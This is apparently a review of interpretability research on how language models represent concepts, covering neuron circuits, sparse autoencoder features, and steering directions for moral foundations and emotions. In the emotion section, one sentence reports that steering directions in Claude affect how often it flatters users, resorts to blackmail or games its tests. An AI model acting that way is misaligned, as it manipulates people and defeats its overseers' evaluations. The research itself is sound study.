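Both tests leave attention running, though, so a faithful circuit isn't the whole mechanism. The averages also appear to come from the task's own sentences. If so, an ablated neuron still carries information those sentences share, such as that a verb comes next. Neither score measures specificity, because the researchers calculate both on the task alone, and ablating a circuit that scores perfectly on one task might ruin performance on several others.

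### Finding the right neurons

Earlier comparisons suggested that neurons were poor building blocks for circuits, but they used the feed-forward layer's output instead of its activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the step from activations to output, called the down-projection, reduces 14,336 activations to 4,096 numbers. Each of these numbers mixes contributions from all the neurons, so it is not a natural unit the way an activation is. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output numbers.

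The researchers also changed how they score neurons. Integrated gradients, the technique behind knowledge neurons, needs many passes through the model and can be noisy. They replaced it with RelP, a method that Jafari and colleagues published in 2025 and that Arora and colleagues developed independently. The score is:

score = (a − a′) × slope

Here a is the neuron's activation on a sentence such as "The parents", a′ is its activation on the matching sentence "The parent", and the slope is how fast m changes with the activation. RelP computes the slope in a simplified copy of the model that holds attention patterns, rescaling factors and the curved part of f fixed at their values for this sentence. The remaining operations are almost all additions and multiplications, so one backward pass is enough.

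The gated neurons in Llama need a correction, because each activation is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose the two are 4x and 3x, multiplied by a third factor frozen at 0.5. The activation is then 6x², which equals 6 when x is 1. The slope at that point is 12, so multiplying it by x would give the input twice as much credit as the neuron's activation. RelP halves the slope at each such product so that the credit matches the activation.

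Because RelP freezes attention, it misses any effect a neuron has by changing which tokens a later layer attends to. The final tests use the original model, so they would show if RelP had missed too much.

### Two hundred neurons for agreement

The main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with four sentence types such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each type, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to select neurons and 40 new pairs to test them. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features needed to be about as large. In two Gemma models, circuits made of neuron activations were also much smaller than circuits made of layer outputs.

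This is much stronger evidence than most searches for concept neurons provide. A random set of 200 neurons would almost certainly leave faithfulness near 0 and completeness near 1. But the new sentences follow the same templates as the old ones, so the test provides little evidence about agreement in ordinary prose. The set of connections is also far less compact than the set of neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

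People can understand some of these neurons from the text that activates them. Neuron 4,140 in layer 17 (L17/N4140) responds to plural nouns in several languages, including plural English abbreviations such as "EVs". But its automatic description, from Choi and colleagues, mentions "words indicating qualities or categories". Other neurons that scored highly at the subject have descriptions about production processes or the word "Times". Someone who searched the descriptions for "plural" would have missed much of the circuit.

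### From Dallas to Austin

The paper's best-known example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model answers "Austin" without writing "Texas", so the researchers wanted to know whether it identifies the state internally. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had used learned features to find such an intermediate step in a Claude model.

In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used RelP to find 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They had already excluded 12 neurons that were active in every dataset. They then picked 23 of the 257 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "say a capital" (four), "say Austin" (three), "Dallas" (two) and "Texas" (two).

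They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes made sense. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another state. If these neurons had only supported the word "Austin", there would be no reason to expect another capital in its place.

The choice of neurons weakens the result somewhat. The researchers chose these 23 from the 257 that the tracing found because their descriptions fitted the proposed explanation. The other 234 may include neurons that do something quite different. Some of the labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

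One neuron in the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079, has a more general role. It is described as responding to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 of their questions about state capitals. For most of the questions, this alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", presumably when they turned the neuron down. This is an impressive exception to the results of Huang and colleagues, who had never obtained the expected answer by changing one neuron in GPT-2 XL.

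Still, the neuron serves a narrow step in answering one kind of question. All 50 questions have the same form. Testing the neuron on the capitals of countries, or on questions about a state's largest city, would show what it contributes more generally.

### Last digits and opposites

Two further experiments involve properties more abstract than a place. In the first, the model added pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the sum. They scored each neuron by its AUROC, the probability that it contributes more to a randomly chosen sum with a given last digit than to one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance, while 1 and 0 both mean perfect separation.

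They found neurons that scored at least 0.9, or at most 0.1, for each of the ten digits. As a control, they ran the same search for remainders after division by other numbers. It found almost nothing except for division by 2 and 5, where the last digit determines the remainder. Few studies of social concepts check this well that their search wouldn't succeed for just any category. The automatic descriptions were again unhelpful. The description of the neuron that best identified sums ending in 1, with an AUROC of 0.999, is about the word "and" before lists.

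In the second experiment, the model named the opposites of six words in nine languages. One neuron perfectly separated the questions about "hot" from the rest, and another separated temperature words from words for size and speed. But the researchers found no neuron that encoded the relation "opposite of" across all the questions. A model can evidently do a task that depends on a relation without having a neuron dedicated to that relation.

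### What the model assumes about its user

The result closest to a socially loaded concept is in the paper's appendix. A user mentions a preference, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks for a Wikipedia-style box of biographical facts about themselves. The researchers write the start of the reply up to the word "gender", so the model must predict the user's gender next. For the weightlifter, it outputs "Male". The researchers then look for neurons whose contribution differs between male, female and non-binary users.

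The table shows some of the neurons they found. The contribution is each neuron's average share of the score behind the model's answer.

| Gender | Neuron | AUROC | Contribution, this gender | Contribution, others | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | L24/N4684 | 1.000 | 5.2% | 1.0% | Gender markers |
| Female | L25/N5082 | 0.902 | 5.0% | 2.3% | Gender indicators |
| Non-binary | L18/N7765 | 0.999 | 10.0% | 1.8% | Gender identity and pronouns |
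| Non-binary | L20/N2837 | 0.999 | 2.7% | 0.1% | LGBTQ+ identities |
| Non-binary | L23/N7782 | 1.000 | 6.7% | 1.1% | Words such as "for" and "as" |
| Non-binary | L7/N6673 | 0.005 | 7.7% | 10.3% | None |

Several descriptions fit well, and the search algorithm didn't use them, so the match is some evidence that these neurons concern gender. The AUROC alone is not evidence of this, as the last row shows. L7/N6673 is one of the 12 neurons that the researchers excluded from the Texas circuit because they were always active and seemed to carry no task-specific information. Seven of those 12 appear in the full table for non-binary users, with scores between 0.005 and 0.140. They contribute to every answer but somewhat less to the one for non-binary users, and that difference is enough for almost perfect separation.

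As with NEAT's gender neurons, it is unclear whether these neurons represent a stereotype, here that someone who lifts weights is a man, or only promote a word such as "Male". Arora and colleagues report no steering in this experiment. They call the dataset "relatively contrived" because it forces the model to state its guess. They also say that the guess is hard to read because it isn't stored at a fixed place in the text.

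A researcher could test for the stereotype by asking the model for something that depends on the user's gender without mentioning gender. If turning down L24/N4684 changed which clothes the model recommended to the weightlifter, the neuron would represent more than a word.

### Grouping neurons automatically

Much of the doubt about the Texas circuit comes from the hand-picking, which the same team tried to remove in a follow-up. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that traces a circuit, groups its neurons and writes the labels. For each neuron, the system records which words in the prompt made it fire and which possible answers it pushed up or down. It groups neurons together only if both records are similar. Two neurons that respond to "Dallas" but have opposite effects therefore go into separate groups, where they don't cancel each other out.

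Describing a neuron using the whole prompt is better than describing it from nearby words. In a test on ordinary web text, the eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's firing only in the first three layers. A neuron for an abstract concept probably depends on more distant context, which a description based on the surrounding phrase could easily miss.

For the groups that people had assembled for the Texas question, the automatic labels predicted what activated a group about as well as an expert's did (0.774 against 0.779 on average). They predicted a group's effect on the answer better than the expert's did (0.812 against 0.648), although the system could keep the best of 20 attempts. The researchers then let the system form 64 groups of its own, and they set each one to zero. Before any group was set to zero, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. With a group labelled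 "capital city first token" set to zero, it answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. With the "Dallas Texas" group set to zero, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma", the start of another state capital's name, rose to 22.1%.

These effects are more convincing because ablating most of the other groups changed little. The system also recovered the intermediate step without anyone choosing neurons to fit it. But the researchers set the number of groups by hand, and the division into steps might disappear with 10 groups or 500. It would be useful to know which numbers of groups preserve it.

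*ADAG* also examines why Llama sometimes gives unsafe medical advice, which is closer to a broad concept. A few groups of neurons strongly affected how often this happened. The two most effective were tied to particular words in the prompt, and another seemed to help the model follow instructions in general. These three groups influence whether the advice is harmful, but none of them plausibly represents "harm".

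### Models with very few connections

Another approach is to train a model whose neurons are easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. When each neuron has so few connections, it is hard for a concept to be spread over many neurons.

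Across 20 tasks with two possible answers, the models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and a second has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the type of closing mark.

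Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new mistake is better evidence of understanding than describing examples the researchers have already seen.

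But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions. Representing a broad social concept would presumably be harder than any of these tasks.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, went down to single weights. They removed a weight everywhere, then restored it only where a written description said it should matter:

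recovery = 1 − (error with the weight restored there − original error) / (error without the weight − original error)

If removing the weight raises the error by 0.010 and restoring it only at the described places cuts this increase to 0.002, recovery is 0.8. Restoring it only at all the other places should give low recovery. A weight passed if recovery was at least 0.75 at the described places and at most 0.25 at the others, provided the description covered no more than half the text. On fresh text, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

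One of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's examples is a neuron that fires on numbers. Its nine incoming weights have separate, narrower roles, such as responding to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. So even "number" can be a label for several more specific detectors. They write their descriptions as short computer programs that check for particular tokens, and they acknowledge that these programs can't express whether a phrase refers to a person, let alone whether it is hateful.

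The test would work for broader concepts if people supplied the labels. A researcher could ablate a supposed set of hate neurons on all text, then restore it only on hateful passages. If the set is specific to hate, this should undo most of the damage, and restoring it only on harmless passages should undo very little.

### Tasks without one right word

The tasks on agreement, state capitals, sums and quotation marks each have a correct next token, and usually an obvious wrong one to compare it with. RelP, like the knowledge-neuron method, traces back from the scores of particular tokens. To study a passage about a rigged exam, a researcher would therefore have to add a question such as "Was this fair?" and trace the answer. The resulting circuit would include neurons for saying "no" as well as any for unfairness, much as Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false neuron promoted the words "true"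 and "yes".

Varying the question could rule out neurons that only promote a particular answer. If half the prompts asked "Was this fair?" and half asked "Was this unfair?", a neuron that only promoted "no" would help with one half and hurt with the other. Neurons that helped with both, and did so for cases as different as biased judges and unequal slices of cake, would be much better candidates for representing fairness. Nobody in this line of work has reported that experiment. The success of small groups on exact tasks is a reason to try it, but doesn't predict the result.

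### When is a group really a direction?

A large enough group of neurons can stop being a neuron-level explanation in any useful sense. Suppose an experimenter adds a fixed amount δᵢ to each of k neurons in one layer. The residual stream then changes by:

δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + … + δₖvₖ

This sum is the same vector on every input, so the intervention is identical to steering along a direction. For example, if v₁ is (1, 0) and v₂ is (0, 1), adding 2 to the first neuron and 1 to the second adds (2, 1). Adding 1 to a third neuron whose output vector is (2, 1) would have the same effect. A layer has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so many different lists of neurons can produce the same direction, and knowing which neurons are on the list doesn't explain the effect.

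Multiplying the activations by a factor α, as in the Texas experiment, is different. The change is:

(α − 1)(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ)

This depends on which neurons are active. A "Texas" neuron that is inactive on a question about Chicago adds nothing, whatever the factor. The intervention therefore uses both what each neuron responds to and what it adds.

Detection has the same ambiguity, because a classifier that adds up weighted activations uses a direction in the layer's activations whether it draws on one neuron or thousands. No exact number of neurons separates an explanation about neurons from one about a direction. Whether the particular neurons can be replaced matters more than how many there are. The explanation is about the direction if another set with the same combined effect works equally well on new text, and about the neurons if the effect depends on these particular ones and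 their separate roles.

By this standard, the groups in the Texas circuit are good candidates for a neuron-level explanation, because each has two to six neurons with roles that people can describe. Han and colleagues' thousands of value neurons are much closer to a direction, because the researchers chose neurons that point along one. Wang and colleagues chose their emotion neurons in a similar way, but also considered when each neuron fired.

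The 200 agreement neurons lie somewhere in between. Circuits built from layer outputs had to be 100 times larger, which suggests that individual neurons matter, but outputs and activations differ in more than their axes. A cleaner test would be to rotate the axes of the activations, as Bau and colleagues did with image networks, and repeat the search. If the circuit then needed thousands of mixed units instead of 200, that would justify explaining agreement in terms of the original neurons.

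## Do directions and learned features capture broad concepts better?

Researchers don't choose what a model's neurons represent, and training doesn't require any neuron to correspond to a concept like hate or fairness. Researchers can instead construct a direction to match a concept they have chosen, or train a second network to learn features without specifying any concepts. Superposition is less of an obstacle to either approach because both can use every dimension of the residual stream at once.

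### From contrasting examples to a direction

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this for the five concerns in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of what people moralise about: Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. They started from an established set of short scenarios and had GPT-5 mini write more, with human checks, until there were about 200 per foundation. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each scenario and computed:

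v = (average over scenarios about the foundation) − (average over contrast scenarios)

They scaled v to length 1. To score a new text with residual stream h, they took the product v · h.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with an average of (5, 2) for Fairness scenarios and (2, 2) for the contrast group. The difference is (3, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A text at (4, 7) scores 4. The 7 doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average on the second dimension. Anything else the groups share cancels out in the same way. *NEAT*'s hate vector lacked this safeguard.

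A direction's meaning depends on the examples it is contrasted with. Yu and colleagues sometimes contrasted a moral foundation with the other four, and sometimes with breaches of social convention written in the same format. Both methods would produce a direction called "Fairness", but the one contrasted with breaches of convention would include anything that moral violations have in common, while the one contrasted with the other foundations would mostly exclude it.

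### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a small network that takes in the model's activations, x, and tries to rebuild them from a few active features:

a = ReLU(W₁x + c)

x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + b

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. There are usually many more features than dimensions in x. Training adjusts the weights W₁, the directions and the constants to minimise:

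loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises feature activity. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Another common version, Top-K, drops the second term and keeps only the K strongest features for each input.

These equations have the same form as the ones for a feed-forward layer, so a feature is a neuron in a second network. The model's own neurons are trained only to help predict text, whereas the penalty pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with just a few features. Researchers hope these features will match meaningful concepts.

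Two papers from Anthropic argued for using features rather than neurons to interpret language models. Bricken and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders on a one-layer transformer, and in a blind comparison a human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Some represented concrete things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and others represented abstract concepts, such as deception and gender bias.

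Templeton and colleagues found a feature related to hatred and slurs. When they raised it to 20 times its highest natural value, the model alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. This suggests that the feature covered the broader subject of hateful language, including objections to it, and not only hate, although such an extreme activation is weak evidence of the feature's normal role.

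The advantage over neurons may also be smaller than these papers suggested. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* makes this claim in its title, and Arora and colleagues needed about as many features as neurons to account for subject-verb agreement.

### Moral foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues built their directions in seven models, each with and without chat training, and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. For each model and foundation, they chose the layer where the direction best separated labelled posts from a baseline, then divided the distance between the two groups' scores by their spread. Before chat training, the results ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, with typical values for each foundation ranging from 0.24 for Loyalty to 0.39 for Authority.

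They describe this as alignment with human moral perception. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a figure of 0.71 would mean that a labelled post outscored a baseline post 69% of the time, and 0.16 would mean 55%, compared with 50% by chance. Picking the best layer for each comparison also makes the results look slightly stronger. In the 8B Llama model before chat training, labelled posts typically scored below the baseline in a third of the layers.

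The directions showed at least some separation between Reddit posts in all 35 combinations of model and foundation, even though the posts are messy and look nothing like the short scenarios used to find the directions. The directions therefore capture more than the style of those scenarios. But a direction that ranks posts correctly only 55–69% of the time can't reliably detect fairness.

Yu and colleagues also see the separate directions as support for moral pluralism, the view that morality has several distinct parts, over the view that all moral judgements are about harm. But the directions are weak support for this, because scenarios about five kinds of harm (to children, animals, customers, neighbours and patients, for example) would also give five different directions.

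To break each foundation into finer parts, they searched existing sparse autoencoders for the features whose directions were closest to the foundation's. GPT-5.1 described each feature from the web passages that activated it most, and people checked the descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B, some Care features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. This fits the idea that a broad concept is a collection of narrower ones, but labels based on top activations have the same weaknesses for features as for neurons.

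They then steered the models and scored their answers to a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 cases, the score for the target foundation rose or fell almost in proportion to the steering strength. Steering with features had a larger effect than steering with the original direction in 17 of the 20 cases where they tried both.

That comparison is weaker evidence about features than it seems. Yu and colleagues summed the directions of the ten closest features and added the same sum to the residual stream whatever the text was about. They were therefore steering along a second direction, built from features chosen for their resemblance to the first. The features may have worked better because they left out noise from the scenarios, but the two methods also used different layers, each chosen because it gave that method its best result.

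As with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, scores could rise just because the model agrees more. The change in the models' political self-placement is stronger evidence. People who stress Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity tend to be more conservative, and steering moved the models' self-placement as the theory predicts.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

The best recent evidence for directions comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. To find a direction for each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

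Some of the resulting directions also reacted to things unrelated to emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore recorded the model's activations on neutral text, found the directions along which these varied most, and removed those components from the emotion directions. They think the emotion directions probably still reflect some quirks of the stories. They read 300 of the stories to check the emotions. Claude wrote all the stories, so each direction reflects what Claude associates with a word such as "proud".

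The directions passed tests that few neuron searches have included. One used twelve messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning, and the matching direction generally responded. Another changed only the number in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The emotion directions responded differently to safe and dangerous doses, which a detector that relied on words like "terrified" could not do.

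All twelve messages also activated the "loving" direction, including one about a break-in. Sofroniew and colleagues connect this with Claude's tendency to reply with empathy. The directions seem to track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, including text the model is about to write, rather than continuously tracking any one character's feelings. Using the "loving" direction to find affectionate messages would therefore produce many false alarms.

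For the main causal test, the researchers gave Claude pairs of activities from a set of 64, such as formatting data or helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked it to choose one from each pair. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Ratings tended to be higher for activities that more strongly activated the "blissful" direction (a correlation of 0.71) and lower for those that more strongly activated the "hostile" direction (−0.74).

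They then steered the model along one emotion's direction while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering toward "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had liked two activities equally, raising one by 212 points would make Claude choose it 77% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the correlation in the unsteered model closely predicted the effect of steering (r = 0.85).

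The model answered with the letter A or B, so, unlike in *NEAT*'s gender test, the result can't come from simply promoting related words, which these directions also do. ("Sad" promotes "grief" and "tears".)

It is less clear that the pattern came from 35 separate concepts. Most emotions are pleasant or unpleasant, so a single direction running from bad to good could produce much of it. In that case, the experiment would have rediscovered sentiment. Comparing emotions that are similarly pleasant but lead to different choices would help to distinguish these explanations. If "calm" raised the ratings of quiet activities and "excited" raised the ratings of adventurous ones, sentiment alone couldn't explain the difference.

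Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the directions influence how often Claude flatters users, resorts to blackmail or games its tests. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything.

### Features that miss part of their concept

Researchers choose a concept before they look for an emotion direction, whereas sparse autoencoders learn features without being given any concepts. Those features often don't match the concepts people have. Even a large set of features is incomplete, because an autoencoder never reconstructs the model's activations exactly. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in Claude's activations, which leaves up to 35% that the features don't capture. If part of the model's representation of unfairness is in that remainder, no feature will reveal it.

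Features also split, so a small autoencoder may have one feature for a broad concept where a larger one has many narrow features. The number of features for a concept therefore depends partly on the autoencoder size the researcher chose. Features also absorb one another. When a specific feature absorbs a general one, the general feature does not activate on some examples of its concept because the specific feature activates instead.

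The penalty in the loss encourages absorption. Suppose an input contains a general concept with direction p and a specific one with direction q, both of length 1 and at right angles. If a separate feature represents each concept, both features have an activation of 1 and the penalty is 2λ. A single feature that points along p + q can rebuild the same input with an activation of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a specific feature that includes the general concept, and the general feature is no longer needed on those inputs.

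*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured these problems with a very simple concept, the first letter of a token. The researchers used 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B and gave the model single tokens without context. In one autoencoder, the main feature for "s" missed 682 of the test tokens that begin with "s". Other features had absorbed 486 of these, and a single feature for the sequence "st" accounted for 306.

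Only 56% of the tokens the "st" feature fired on began with "s". The rest had "st" elsewhere, as in "isStatic", so the feature was not just a narrower version of the "s" feature. None of the 7,067 absorbing features across the autoencoders was just a narrower version of the general feature it replaced.

Making the autoencoder less sparse reduces absorption but causes a different problem. The table shows averages over the 26 letters for Top-K autoencoders with about 65,000 features.

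| Average number of features active per token | 40 | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter's tokens on which only a narrower feature fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Precision of the letter's main feature | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Letters for which that feature fires on at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

With 40 active features, the main feature is fairly precise but misses many cases of its letter. With 640, it covers about nine letters, so it is polysemantic like many neurons. If the same happened with hate, an autoencoder with few active features might have a "hate" feature that did not fire on threats because a separate threat feature did, and one with many active features might have a single feature that covered hate, anger and politics.

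Descriptions of features are not reliable either. A language model found descriptive rules for 79% of randomly chosen features, but only 26% of the features had a rule that passed a test on new tokens. Many features depend on context, so a test with isolated tokens probably understates how well people could describe them.

### Concepts that only combinations express

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when the tokens that activate a feature, or several features together, match that set. A single feature gives only one flat boundary between activations, so it can't isolate a cluster surrounded by other points. Several boundaries together can enclose the cluster. In one of their two-dimensional tests, the best single feature had an F1 of 0.41, while a combination of four features that all had to be active reached 0.85.

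They found natural examples in Gemma by looking at 120 pairs of features that often fire together. In one pair, a feature for names from the ancient world, such as Hadrian and Pompeii, and a feature for words like "vintage" and "archaic" both fired on words about ancient times. A language model could describe the overlap well for 37 of the 120 pairs, but almost none of these overlaps matched an existing feature.

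The researchers then tried to work back from each of the 37 descriptions to a single feature. For each description, they collected all the tokens that fitted it and found the smallest feature that fired on most of those tokens. On average, only 19% of the tokens that activated this feature fitted the description (a precision of 0.19). For a description about farming terms, the search returned a feature for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

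Some of that failure comes from the matching rule. Requiring a feature to cover most of a concept tends to select features that fire on many tokens. The features in this test fired on a median of 9,798 tokens, compared with 110 for the original overlaps. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues described features for letters and tried to find them again. They succeeded 26% of the time when they looked for the smallest feature with enough coverage, and 66% of the time when they looked for the best F1. The 19% figure shows how badly a search can go when a concept exists only as a combination and the method must return one unit. It is not a general rate at which descriptions of features are correct.

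Requiring every feature in a combination to be active can limit how well it captures a broad concept, because the region it covers must include everything between any two of its points. Suppose a crude slur and a polite call to strip a minority of its rights are far apart in the model's state, with a newspaper report on racism between them. Any such combination that covers both hateful texts will also cover the report. A rule that applies when any one of several features is active would avoid this, and would suit a concept made up of slurs, threats and dehumanising comparisons. But it would lose the gain in precision that Zhang and colleagues found, because it would include every feature's false alarms.

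### Simple methods that use labels

When researchers already know which concept they want, learned features have often performed worse than simpler methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to detect and steer concepts in two Gemma models. The difference between the model's average activations on text with and without the concept was among the best methods for detection, and plain prompting was the best for steering. Sparse autoencoder features were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from descriptions of those features.

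*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers trained on features with classifiers trained on the model's raw activations, using 113 datasets. Features had no consistent advantage, even with few examples or unreliable labels, where a short list of meaningful features ought to help. Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar conclusion that year about a more socially relevant concept, harmful intent in users' requests. A simple classifier on the residual stream detected harmful intent almost perfectly, including in new kinds of prompt, while classifiers built on a few features did worse.

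The comparison with AxBench is partly unfair to features, because directions are fitted to labelled examples of a concept, while features are chosen by descriptions that may be wrong. Features also remain useful when researchers don't know what to look for, since they can't build a direction for a concept they haven't thought of. But people already have the concepts of hate, fairness and envy, and for these the results favour directions.

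### Does a direction explain the concept or only label it?

Two groups of texts almost always have different average activations, so subtracting one average from the other gives a direction for almost any pair of groups. A "fairness" direction could therefore just reflect what the chosen scenarios happened to mention. Datasets for finding neurons have the same problem, but it is in one respect worse for directions, because a search for neurons can find none.

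Whether a direction deserves its label therefore depends on how it behaves on text not used to build it. The emotion directions have good support on such text, because they responded to a dangerous dose in a sentence with no emotional vocabulary and changed choices between letters. The moral directions have weaker support outside the questionnaires.

Even a well-tested direction leaves out most of the mechanism. It doesn't show what in a rigged exam moves the model's state towards "unfair", or what later layers do with the changed state. Neurons are more useful for investigating both questions, because each one has an input vector and an output vector. Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches by scoring neurons on how far they pushed the model along an emotion's direction. Researchers can use a direction this way to identify what needs explaining, then examine the neurons and attention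 heads that write to it as possible explanations.

Finding a direction for a concept also doesn't establish whose version of the concept the model has. Yu and colleagues note that recent versions of Moral Foundations Theory divide Fairness into equality and proportionality. If one sibling gets a larger slice of cake for having baked it, the division is unequal but may be proportional. A single Fairness direction averages over scenarios of both kinds, so a researcher can't tell from it that people disagree about them.

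Much of the apparent advantage of directions over neurons comes from comparing different studies, with different models, concepts and tests. Yu and colleagues tested directions and features with the same questionnaire but didn't include neurons. A three-way comparison could use the same labelled texts about unfairness to find a direction (the difference between averages), the best set of up to 50 features, and the best set of up to 50 neurons. It could then test all three on a second collection of texts, labelled under different rules and free of words like "unfair".

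To compare causal effects, the researcher would adjust each intervention until it changed the model's judgements of unfairness by the same amount, then measure the damage to its judgements about cruelty, its neutral discussion of exams and courts, and its handling of ordinary text. Without that adjustment, the method with the strongest intervention would look the most effective. If intervening on the 50 neurons produced the same change as intervening on the direction, with no more damage, the neuron-level account would be preferable because it explains more about how the model works.
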